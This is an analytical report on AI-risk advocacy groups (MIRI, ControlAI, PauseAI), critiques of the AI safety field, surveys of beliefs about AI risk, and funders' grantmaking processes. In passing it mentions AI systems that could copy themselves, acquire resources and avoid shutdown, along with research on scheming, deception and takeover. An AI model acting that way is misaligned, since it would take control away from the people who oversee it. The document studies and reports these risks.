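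The history is partly right. MIRI began as an attempt to speed AI up, and its founder introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor. The inference from these origins to what advocates believe now is much weaker. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The paper is mainly about the people who build AGI, not those who campaign against them. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety there, concedes that many employees of companies building AGI reject the movement's visions or don't know of the connection. The same must be true of many advocates. Encode began with algorithms in the justice system, and people can fear that AI will kill everyone without sharing the beliefs of any of the seven movements.

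In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to critics who impute malign intent to the founding figures of AI safety, and they call it an oversimplification to suppose that everyone in the field is a committed longtermist. Both objections apply to Gebru and Torres, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not name them when raising either one. They think confrontation can be useful when it rests on careful scholarship and exposes hidden assumptions and power relations. One commenter on Transformer was blunter, praising its article on insularity for drawing a distinction about people's motives that the commenter thought Gebru and Torres often miss.

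The TESCREAL argument's main claim about donors is that their money crowds out other views. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, told Hendrix that wealthy adherents had built a funnel to pull scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. Metcalf put their spending on fellowships in the US Congress at $10 million a year and asked how many other worldviews would be available without it. This is a survival effect across a whole field, which can occur without anyone in the funnel changing their mind if people with other views can't find comparable support. Metcalf made the argument in conversation and did not compare the spending with the other side's.

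*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) tried to test the argument on published research. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro see this as the legacy that Gebru and Torres describe.

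The counts look fairly sound for what they measure. A second model matched 85% of the first model's labels for social harm, and a human reader favored the original label in 73% of the sampled disagreements. The interpretation is less secure because Silva and Oduro told the model to put work on social bias in language models under ethics unless it mainly concerned frontier safety, so a paper about racial bias would rarely have been classified as safety research. They acknowledge this and rely on measures they consider independent of the sorting, such as the vocabulary papers use for racial harm. Even so, a field full of engineers who study the internal workings of models would produce similar numbers whatever its intellectual predecessors believed.

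Another of their findings does not fit the TESCREAL story well. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) dealt mainly with keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, attacks on models and training models to behave well accounted for 72%. Either most safety researchers do not focus much on catastrophe, or they write about it in blog posts and reports that these conferences do not publish. In both cases, conference papers are a poor record of the beliefs that advocates and donors share.

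### How closed is the field?

Whether a field is closed depends partly on what its members count as part of it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that AI safety researchers usually describe their field broadly, as the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of private power, but in practice members often treat such work as marginal or as someone else's subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the broad definition the field's "manifest" concept, the one people think they use, and the narrower one its "operative" concept, the one that governs what they do.

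What counts as AI safety affects whom researchers read, whom politicians invite as experts and which subjects get funded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to change the definition so that work on social harm and work on catastrophe compete on their merits. They rely on definitions and examples, which show that the broader and narrower concepts differ but not how many people use the narrower one.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the keywords in the author's papers, then mapped who had written with whom. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% stayed within one field. If the authors with a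 purely safety or purely ethics record had paired up at random, about half of the links between them would have done so.

The links between the sides are also fragile, since 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of links within the same side rose to 90.7%.

Safety is only slightly more closed than ethics by this measure. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with their own side, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers. Just over half of the 4,564 authors on the map had a mixed record. Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, because people can read and answer each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

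AI safety and AI ethics research overlap more in their topics than in their authors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Almost all the work on environmental inequity and the management of workers by algorithm was in the ethics papers, while almost all the work on AI systems that improve themselves or collude was in the safety papers. Both fields studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often for different reasons.

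To track change over time, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that turns each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the safety and ethics papers were in each year. The two groups of papers moved closer together, mostly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of this may come from researchers' use of AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike. They also left out blog posts, where many of the field's arguments first appear, so any convergence they found applies only to safety researchers who write for academics.

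*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, and interviewed 17, about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. Respondents from every discipline valued this research, but those with technical backgrounds tended to value it less and worked across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics people together, so their sample probably makes the field look more open than it is. About 71% of respondents worked in universities, and the survey was not designed to measure belief in catastrophe.

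### Surveys and forecasts

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the safety community should do. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each view is.

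The best-known large surveys of beliefs about AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund. In late 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Most of these people had no connection with the safety movement, so some concern about catastrophe exists outside the groups that the donors fund.

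How much concern there is is harder to say, because most people who receive such surveys ignore them. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that an earlier AI Impacts survey had a response rate of only about 17%. If worried researchers reply at a different rate from the others, the result can be badly distorted. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and that 27% of them reply, against 13% of the other 700. The survey gets replies from 81 worried researchers and 91 others. Its response rate is 17%, and 47% of its respondents are worried, compared with 30% of all 1,000 researchers.

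The same commenter also objected to treating surveys of people who work on long-term AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind as expert opinion. The commenter compared this to polling specialists in the philosophy of religion to find out whether most philosophers believe in God. People choose that specialism partly because of what they already believe. Any survey of advocacy staff would have the same problem.

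The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, tested whether informed people with opposite views on AI risk could persuade each other. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024), and Open Philanthropy funded the work. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists in the subject, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read the same arguments, debated them and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answer would most change their minds.

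Neither side changed its estimates much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. The two sides were much closer on the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery.

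FRI picked its participants because they disagreed, so these figures don't measure how many people hold either view. They do suggest that such beliefs are hard to change. If eight weeks of argument could not shift either side, a grant is more likely to attract people who already agree with a donor than to convert those who don't. But a grant can last for years, and it can change what people work on even if their estimates stay the same.

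Some of the predictions behind such estimates can now be checked. In 2022 FRI ran a larger tournament that included questions about the near future, and in 2025 it checked the answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both did so that July. Across all the near-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results gave neither group much reason to defer to the other about catastrophe.

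FRI also set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025, which asks a standing group of experts new forecasting questions every month. Because the same people answer each time, researchers can see when they change their minds, which a single survey can't show. FRI designed the panel to track expectations about AI, not to compare members' answers with their sources of income.

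## What the groups say about themselves

Surveys and forecasting panels record what individuals believe. A group's own publications also show what it wants governments to do, how it expects campaigning to achieve that and, sometimes, who gave it money and when. If its positions and gifts are both dated, a reader can check whether the group changed its position before or after a large gift. Most of these publications are meant to win over supporters and donors, so a mission statement reveals little about what staff think in private. Passages in which staff disagree with their own organisation, or admit they don't know who will fund a plan, are better evidence, although many donors in this field value candour and may reward it.

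### Three groups that want a halt

MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI all fear that companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that it could cause human extinction. All three want an international agreement to prevent it. They disagree about why governments have not already acted, and each bases its campaign on its own explanation.

MIRI reached its position after about two decades of research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the reasoning in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. A few months earlier, MIRI's researchers had given a median estimate of nine years until AGI. Bourgon wrote that people understood far too little about alignment to make such a system safe, and that most of the field was working on side issues or assuming the hardest problems away. MIRI reasons that if the research can't be ready in time,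 the only safe course is not to build the system. It wants the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until scientists understand it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless people. Failing that, it wants them to prepare an "off switch", the laws and technical controls they would need to shut down dangerous projects later.

Bourgon said policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI's communications staff try to alarm the public and officials, and its governance staff prepare plans for officials to use once they are alarmed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one such plan, which would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI.

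Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. Only MIRI has described those conversations, and it thought it was too early to judge the book's effect.

ControlAI thinks the main obstacle to a ban is that nobody has explained the danger to the people in charge. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour (2026) write that most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard the danger explained plainly, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win them over. They argue that governments rarely take bold positions unprompted because officials respond to colleagues, relatives, news and the next election, and that a ban becomes a priority only when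 pressure comes from all of these directions. They also think the pressure must be about extinction in particular, since officials who only vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that each country ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit certain steps toward it, such as building AI that automates AI research, and license advanced systems. Countries that had done this would then press for a treaty.

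ControlAI runs its campaign like a sales operation. Staff brief a lawmaker, ask for a public signature on a statement and count the signatures. By spring 2026 it had 120 supporters, 110 of them in the UK. Yet Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany. Either politicians there were harder to persuade or ControlAI had asked fewer of them to sign. As evidence of progress in Canada, it instead cites a series of parliamentary hearings that followed half a year of work by one employee with no policy background. By ControlAI's own account, a country that adopted a ban would have to give up economic and military advantages, a far greater sacrifice than a politician makes by signing a statement.

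Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning a ban on ASI at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million a year. On these figures, the first $50 million a year adds ten percentage points at $5 million each, and the next $450 million adds twenty at $22.5 million each. The figures are guesses. When the plan appeared on LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, readers objected that a footnote attributed the odds mostly to gut feeling. An author answered that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers, and they changed the title. Their agreement is weak evidence, because two colleagues who designed a plan together are likely to share its blind spots.

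PauseAI doubts that information is enough. Its *Theory of Change* blames the race between companies and between countries, in which nobody wants to stop alone. It proposes either a treaty or pressure on the few firms that dominate the supply of AI chips, namely Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML. PauseAI expects the whole industry to stop if any one of these firms does.

In a mid-2026 fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI describe what they see as a weakness of briefing lawmakers. They imagine a ControlAI expert convincing a member of the European Parliament, who then does nothing because no voters have written to her about AI and acting would mean a fight with a growing industry. They say that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI in Brussels but asked for more public support.

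They list five conditions for a pause: public demand, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan, and an organisation ready to act when a shocking event creates an opportunity. PauseAI hopes to supply public demand, political will and readiness, while policy groups and experts would supply the rest. If each condition had a 60% chance and none affected the others, the chance of all five would be about 8%. Strong public demand would make political will more likely, which improves the odds. Fournes is more than 80% confident of a narrower outcome, that ten times the money would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years.

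### Halt or regulate

Other groups want rules for the industry rather than a general halt. In 2026, according to ArcaMax, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI objected that a federal AI bill would prevent states from passing stricter laws. But the Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the bill's attention to catastrophe and loss of control. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which favours American leadership in chips, also works within the existing industry.

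Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty that falls between these positions. Countries would agree in advance to pause AI if their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found the risk unacceptable. Governments would not have to decide now whether to pause, but the testers would have a great deal of responsibility. PauseAI's 2024 proposal warned against relying fully on such tests.

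Groups that want rules and groups that want a ban can still support the same bill. In July 2026 Rep. Lieu's office announced one in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The bill would let regulators slow, restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system depending on the threat it posed, and would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI all backed it. A shutdown power is a useful emergency measure for groups that want rules and a step toward a ban for groups that want one, much like MIRI's off switch. ControlAI's plan also includes licensing, so the two sides disagree more about where policy should end up than about the next law.

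Campaigners who want to ban "superintelligence" may also disagree about what the word means. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban it and to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of mental tasks. ControlAI uses the word for systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The Sanders-Casar ban would therefore stop a developer much earlier than a ban based on ControlAI's definition, but campaigners could support both under the same slogan.

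The groups say less about what would follow a halt. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI. In *Pause World*, she imagines a body like the United Nations overseeing the treaty, so that people could debate how much AI they should build. Bourgon wrote for MIRI that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. MIRI's leaders still hold the hopes for a transformed future that inspired its founders, though some critics take these groups to be hostile to technology itself.

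### Officials, companies and the public

ControlAI concentrates on private briefings and PauseAI is known for protests, but PauseAI's German chapter has also briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and ControlAI has helped Americans send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. Da Rui and Fournes describe protests as a way to show politicians how many voters care. They want to be distinct from radical groups that defy the law, and they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

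Some critics fear that persuading officials will make the AI race worse. One commenter on ControlAI's plan said Elon Musk's early worry about AI had led him to help found OpenAI, and predicted that politicians who understood how powerful AI might become would want it for military and social control. One of the plan's authors replied that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research whatever they hear, while democracies tend toward caution because they spread decisions among many people. The commenter answered that seeking power is a politician's job. This is a strong answer because, if people keep doing their usual work whatever they hear, as the author argued, then the politicians ControlAI is briefing will keep seeking power.

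MIRI addresses part of the worry in a memo on China, updated in October 2026, which collects statements in which the Chinese government and prominent figures say they want to cooperate on AI. Such statements make talks more plausible, but a government can make them while building data centres as fast as it can.

The groups' attitudes to AI companies range from cooperation to open blame. Miotti and colleagues accuse company leaders of avoiding the word "extinction" in public, and say many of the companies' researchers are worried in private. Da Rui and Fournes distinguish between executives who stay in the race because they think it is inevitable and those who are reckless. They hope a treaty would let the first kind leave the race and would restrain the second.

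MIRI's staff have disagreed about strategy. In Bourgon's strategy post, one researcher expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building an academic consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. The researcher wanted MIRI to keep a strong focus on technical work, where its skills were rarer. Others at MIRI chose differently, but MIRI published the dissent under its own name, which is evidence that it tolerated disagreement when it changed course.

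Groups also disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about problems people already have. ControlAI now talks only about extinction. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) recorded that it used to campaign on deepfakes as well. A critic on LessWrong accused its leaders of deliberately blurring existential risk with other harms. Miotti answered with a list of their public statements about extinction going back to 2023. The list shows that they didn't hide their main concern, but it doesn't show how they presented the deepfake campaign to people who cared only about deepfakes.

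PauseAI's 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about catastrophe. It reaches people who would not respond to talk of extinction, but it may recruit members who would be satisfied by job protection.

### Would a popular movement help?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest case against a mass movement in September 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht argues that most public support for regulating AI does not come from fear of losing control of it, so a large movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies, and those worries could easily come to dominate it.

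Leicht adds that members would struggle to follow the policy changes that AI safety needs. People join a movement for a specific demand and may feel betrayed if leaders drop it, but the right policy keeps changing with the technology. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. AI safety leaders would struggle to justify a new demand because they couldn't measure a reduction in extinction risk in the same way.

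Leicht also thinks a movement could weaken the support that already exists. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, after populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon opposed the ban. Leicht believes senators listened because the opposition seemed to come from ordinary voters. If AI safety funders had paid to organise it, the industry could have dismissed it as "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. Protesters' mistakes would also damage experts funded by the same donors. Leicht would prefer small groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, which represents young people, and he urges funders to distance themselves publicly from efforts to build a movement.

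PauseAI's own record supports part of this argument. Its October 2024 proposal called for stopping the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, with limits of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training and a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) (PauseAI, 2024). A year later, Leicht used a limit at the same level of computing power as an example of a demand that had become unworkable. But PauseAI has since asked more simply for a halt to frontier AI, which does not go out of date each time a company releases a model. The simpler demand is also vaguer, so a politician could satisfy supporters of a "pause" with a law that pauses very little.

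The astroturf argument is weaker. Leicht concedes in a footnote that PauseAI played a tiny part in the fight over state laws, so that fight did not test what happens when a funded movement takes part. He also calls the push for a movement "well-funded", but that does not fit PauseAI, which had spent less than $600,000 in three years. His alternative is open to the same charge, because Encode receives money from FLI and SFF, and opponents can link its campaigns to safety funders too.

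Da Rui and Fournes answer the fear of capture with rules. PauseAI's chapters must accept its core documents and code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use its name. These rules protect the name better than the movement, since members can leave and campaign for something else. PauseAI's best evidence against capture comes from the London march of February 2026. It says that people who had come because of present-day harms decided on their own to demand a pause, but it is the only source for this claim.

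Their positive case has gaps as well. One sympathetic politician who asks for public support may believe in the cause, or may be looking for a polite way to do nothing. They admit that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong political constituency behind it, but argue that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI. That may be right, but stronger incentives make their task harder as well as more necessary. They also cite studies that found people join risky campaigns mainly through friends who already belong, which is a slow way to grow if superintelligence is a few years away. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI.

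BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* reached the same conclusion as PauseAI after about 30 interviews with people who work on AI safety, mainly in Britain. Such interviews can show that insiders perceive a gap in advocacy, but not whether a movement would change how politicians vote. Neither Leicht nor PauseAI has much evidence on that.

### How the groups account for their money

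MIRI discloses more about its donors than the law requires charities to. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve contributors of at least $500,000 each, including Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, Buterin and the Thiel Foundation, and links to audits for every year from 2016 to 2025. MIRI's *Top Contributors* adds totals, with $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, $5.4 million from Buterin and $3.4 million from SFF. But three of the twelve largest contributors, including the one MIRI lists first, are anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so outsiders can't compare their opinions with MIRI's.

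ControlAI discloses much less. It names no donors on its "About" page, and US law does not require it to. German law requires lobbyists to register, and ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register (2026) lists gifts as its main source of money for 2025. That rules out sales of services as the main source, but little else.

PauseAI published its budget needs in unusual detail because it was running out of money. In mid-2026 it could pay its staff only until October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Part of the $1 million would pay for a fundraiser so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". Da Rui and Fournes say one way their movement could fail is by absorbing money that would do more good elsewhere. They propose to watch for this partly by asking trusted advisers, who are likely to come from the same community.

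Several groups, including FLI and Encode, protect their independence by refusing money from AI companies. This rule protects them from the industry's commercial interests but not from dependence on one philanthropist. GovAI, a research organisation, is a useful comparison. Its *Conflict of Interest* says that it does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations and will reject any gift that it believes might compromise its work. By its own account, most of its money has come from Open Philanthropy. A group that already agrees with its main donor will rarely believe that the donor's gift compromises it.

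### MIRI's change of strategy and the money

MIRI is the clearest case for comparing a group's position before and after a large gift, because it published dated accounts of its strategy and finances. The table draws on Bourgon's post, Gretta Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), MIRI's end-of-year update (2024), and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

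| Date | Strategy | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 to 2021 | Leaders judge that the research push of 2017 has largely failed and begin to scale it back | Major gifts arrive |
| 2023 | MIRI turns to policy and public campaigning | It lives on reserves, with no fundraiser since 2019 |
| May 2024 | Its stated objective is to "Shut it Down", meaning frontier AI development worldwide | Still on reserves |
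| December 2024 | The new teams are growing | About $16 million in reserves, but MIRI doesn't know whether its old donors will back the new work |
| December 2025 | MIRI campaigns for an international halt | $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF, against a target of $6 million |
| Early 2026 | The same | $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor |

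Moskovitz's $10 million therefore cannot have caused MIRI's demand for a halt, which was at least two years old when he gave it. Selection fits the order of events much better, since MIRI's position had been public for years. That position also differed sharply from that of the people around Open Philanthropy.

MIRI received the major gifts of 2020 and 2021 before it changed strategy, but those donors probably didn't push for the change, because in 2024 MIRI was unsure whether the people who had funded its research would also fund its campaigning. MIRI did say the new strategy might be easier to fund, since its argument was simpler and the public had become more interested. But it said this after changing course, and it thought it equally possible that the strategy would be harder to fund. Bourgon said at the time that MIRI changed course because it had lost hope in research and was surprised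 by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after ChatGPT.

The earlier gifts probably also gave MIRI the freedom to change its mind without asking anyone, because it had enough in reserve to spend several years on work that its donors had not chosen. A group with four months' money, like PauseAI in 2026, does not have that freedom.

MIRI's position did not visibly change after the new gifts. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) still wrote that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) records that Bourgon was due to debate at Yale that season on whether governments should ban superintelligence. The May wording is milder than the book's flat prediction that everyone would die, but MIRI had already called extinction "extremely likely" rather than certain in 2024. Still, a few months is a short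 time to look for influence. The gifts of early 2026 came to $12.9 million, more than MIRI expected to spend that year, and the prospect of a second such gift could affect its choices for a long time. These posts also would not show whether staff had quietly dropped a project to avoid upsetting a donor.

Between its 2024 proposal and its 2026 fundraising post, PauseAI dropped the GPT-4 limit from its main demand, replaced a loose leadership of about twenty people with a small paid executive team, and began to describe itself much more in terms of voters and constituencies. It received no gift on the scale of MIRI's, so new technology and new leaders can evidently bring about such revisions on their own.

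MIRI and PauseAI also make similar demands, but they have had very different success with donors. MIRI received more than twenty times as much in a few weeks of 2026 as PauseAI had spent in three years. MIRI's bestselling book, its long acquaintance with the field's main funders, and doubts like Leicht's about mass movements could all explain that gap. Wealthy donors' dislike of halting AI development can't explain it alone. No such comparison is possible for ControlAI, because its change from a mixture of issues to extinction alone is on record but the dates of the gifts it received are not.

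## Grant records: who pays for advocacy

ControlAI does not name its donors, but several donors publish their grants. These lists, and the tax filings of the charities they fund, give amounts and dates that a group may leave out of its own account. Some donors also describe how they choose grants, which shows where their opinions could affect a decision.

### The largest donors

In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). The figure rose to $351 million in 2025, and in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) Coefficient Giving expected it to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone the organisation committed $352 million, more than the $330 million that, according to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy had given to the whole field by 2023.

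The other major funding sources are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and runs some funds of its own. The table lists it alongside Coefficient Giving, SFF and FLI.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Largest donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Good Ventures |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | Not public |
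| SFF | $34.9 million | $20–40 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| FLI | About $46 million spent, more than half of it on grants | No estimate | Vitalik Buterin |

The Longview figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers. Its 2026 estimate is rough because it is double the growth in Longview's published total over six months.

The digest lists eleven funders that gave a total of about $550 million in 2025. It attributes $400 million of that, or 72%, to Coefficient Giving. The share is about 70% if we use Coefficient Giving's own lower figure or add FLI's grants, which the digest omits. The estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving's spending more than doubles, but its share falls to 56%, mostly because of increased giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

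Some of these funders draw on the same donors. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $16 million in general support in October 2024. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give $20 million in 2026, got its first money from donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz. A group that loses one funder's support and applies to another may therefore be asking for the same person's money.

Good Ventures' share also differs slightly from Coefficient Giving's, because Coefficient Giving directs other donors' money too. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. If all the outside money had gone to AI, Good Ventures would have supplied only about $150 million of the $351 million. The true figure is probably much higher, because Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen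 causes and the outside money is unlikely to have gone to only one.

More donors would not necessarily bring more variety of opinion. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that she had always meant Coefficient Giving's research to serve "any donors operating from similar principles".

### How Coefficient Giving decides

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages:

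1. A staff member, the investigator, finds a possible grantee, usually without an application, and asks senior colleagues whether the idea is worth pursuing.
2. The investigator studies the group for one to three months, which takes up about 20 hours of the group's own time.
3. The investigator makes the case in writing, and senior staff decide whether to approve it.
4. Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a body that can pay it, such as the Good Ventures foundation or a donor-advised fund, which makes legal checks.
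5. The investigator asks for news of the work, commonly every six months, and investigates again before any renewal.

More than 99.5% of the grants that reach the fourth stage go through, even though that stage looks like the donor's decision, so opinions about which groups deserve money matter mostly in the first three. In a 2016 description of how it selects grants, Open Philanthropy said it found a grant especially compelling when the recipient seemed unusually competent "and/or aligned with our values".

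The process also lets the donor influence what groups do. Discussion among Coefficient Giving's senior staff occasionally leads to substantial changes in a proposal, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra employee, which the investigator then takes back to the group. Coefficient Giving is also proud of cases in which its staff encouraged groups to propose bigger plans. A group that accepts such a suggestion has changed what it does because of a donor, whether or not the suggestion was good.

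Donors sometimes help create the groups they fund. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. Neither is an advocacy group, but if donors helped create advocacy groups this way, those groups would have no opinions from before the funding to compare with their later ones.

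The donors themselves used to judge individual grants. In 2016 each one needed approval from both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. In 2017 the organisation added a rule about how far its specialists could depart from the two leaders' views:

- At least half of a specialist's grantmaking had to consist of grants that both leaders understood and supported.
- For at least 90%, the leaders had to be able to imagine supporting the grant if they knew more.
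- Up to 10% could fail both tests.

A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Tuna and Moskovitz still sit on the four-member board that governs the company employing the grantmakers, and Tuna chairs it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Their opinions probably now affect individual grants less than they affect the choice of senior staff and how much each cause receives. The two can also rule out a kind of work altogether, as Good Ventures did in 2024 and 2025.

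### Why a donor might prefer research

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* why it avoided some policy goals. It could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it, perhaps by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. It called this problem "sign uncertainty" because the effect of success could be positive or negative.

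In the post's example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. Another grant with the same chance of success and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected value of 40 − 20 = 20 units, half as much for the same money.

Advocacy is more exposed to this problem than research is, because a bad law can last for decades while a useless paper only wastes money. But the size of the penalty depends on the donor's guess about the chance of harm. A donor who put that chance at 5% instead of 20% would value the second grant at 35 units, nearly as much as the first. Two donors using the same method can therefore reach opposite decisions about a campaign because they disagree about regulation.

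Open Philanthropy's governance grants from 2015 to 2020 fit this reasoning. They went mostly to universities and think tanks, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center. FLI also received several, but Open Philanthropy estimated that less than 35% of each supported governance work. The grants show what Open Philanthropy preferred before campaigning groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI existed, so they are weak evidence of whether it would have turned those groups down.

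### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

SFF gives recommenders much more responsibility. Its announced rounds grew from $2 million in 2019 to $34.9 million in 2025, as Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the results of the 2025 round show. A round works roughly like this:

1. A group fills in a form, which also requests a "speculation grant", a quick early payment.
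2. "Speculators" approve or refuse the request. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses them, and they weigh SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own judgement.
3. Recommenders, on whom the funder has agreed, read the applications that pass and estimate how much good each extra dollar would do.
4. Tallinn makes a similar estimate for each recommender, which affects how much money follows that person's judgement.
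5. Software combines the estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the results.

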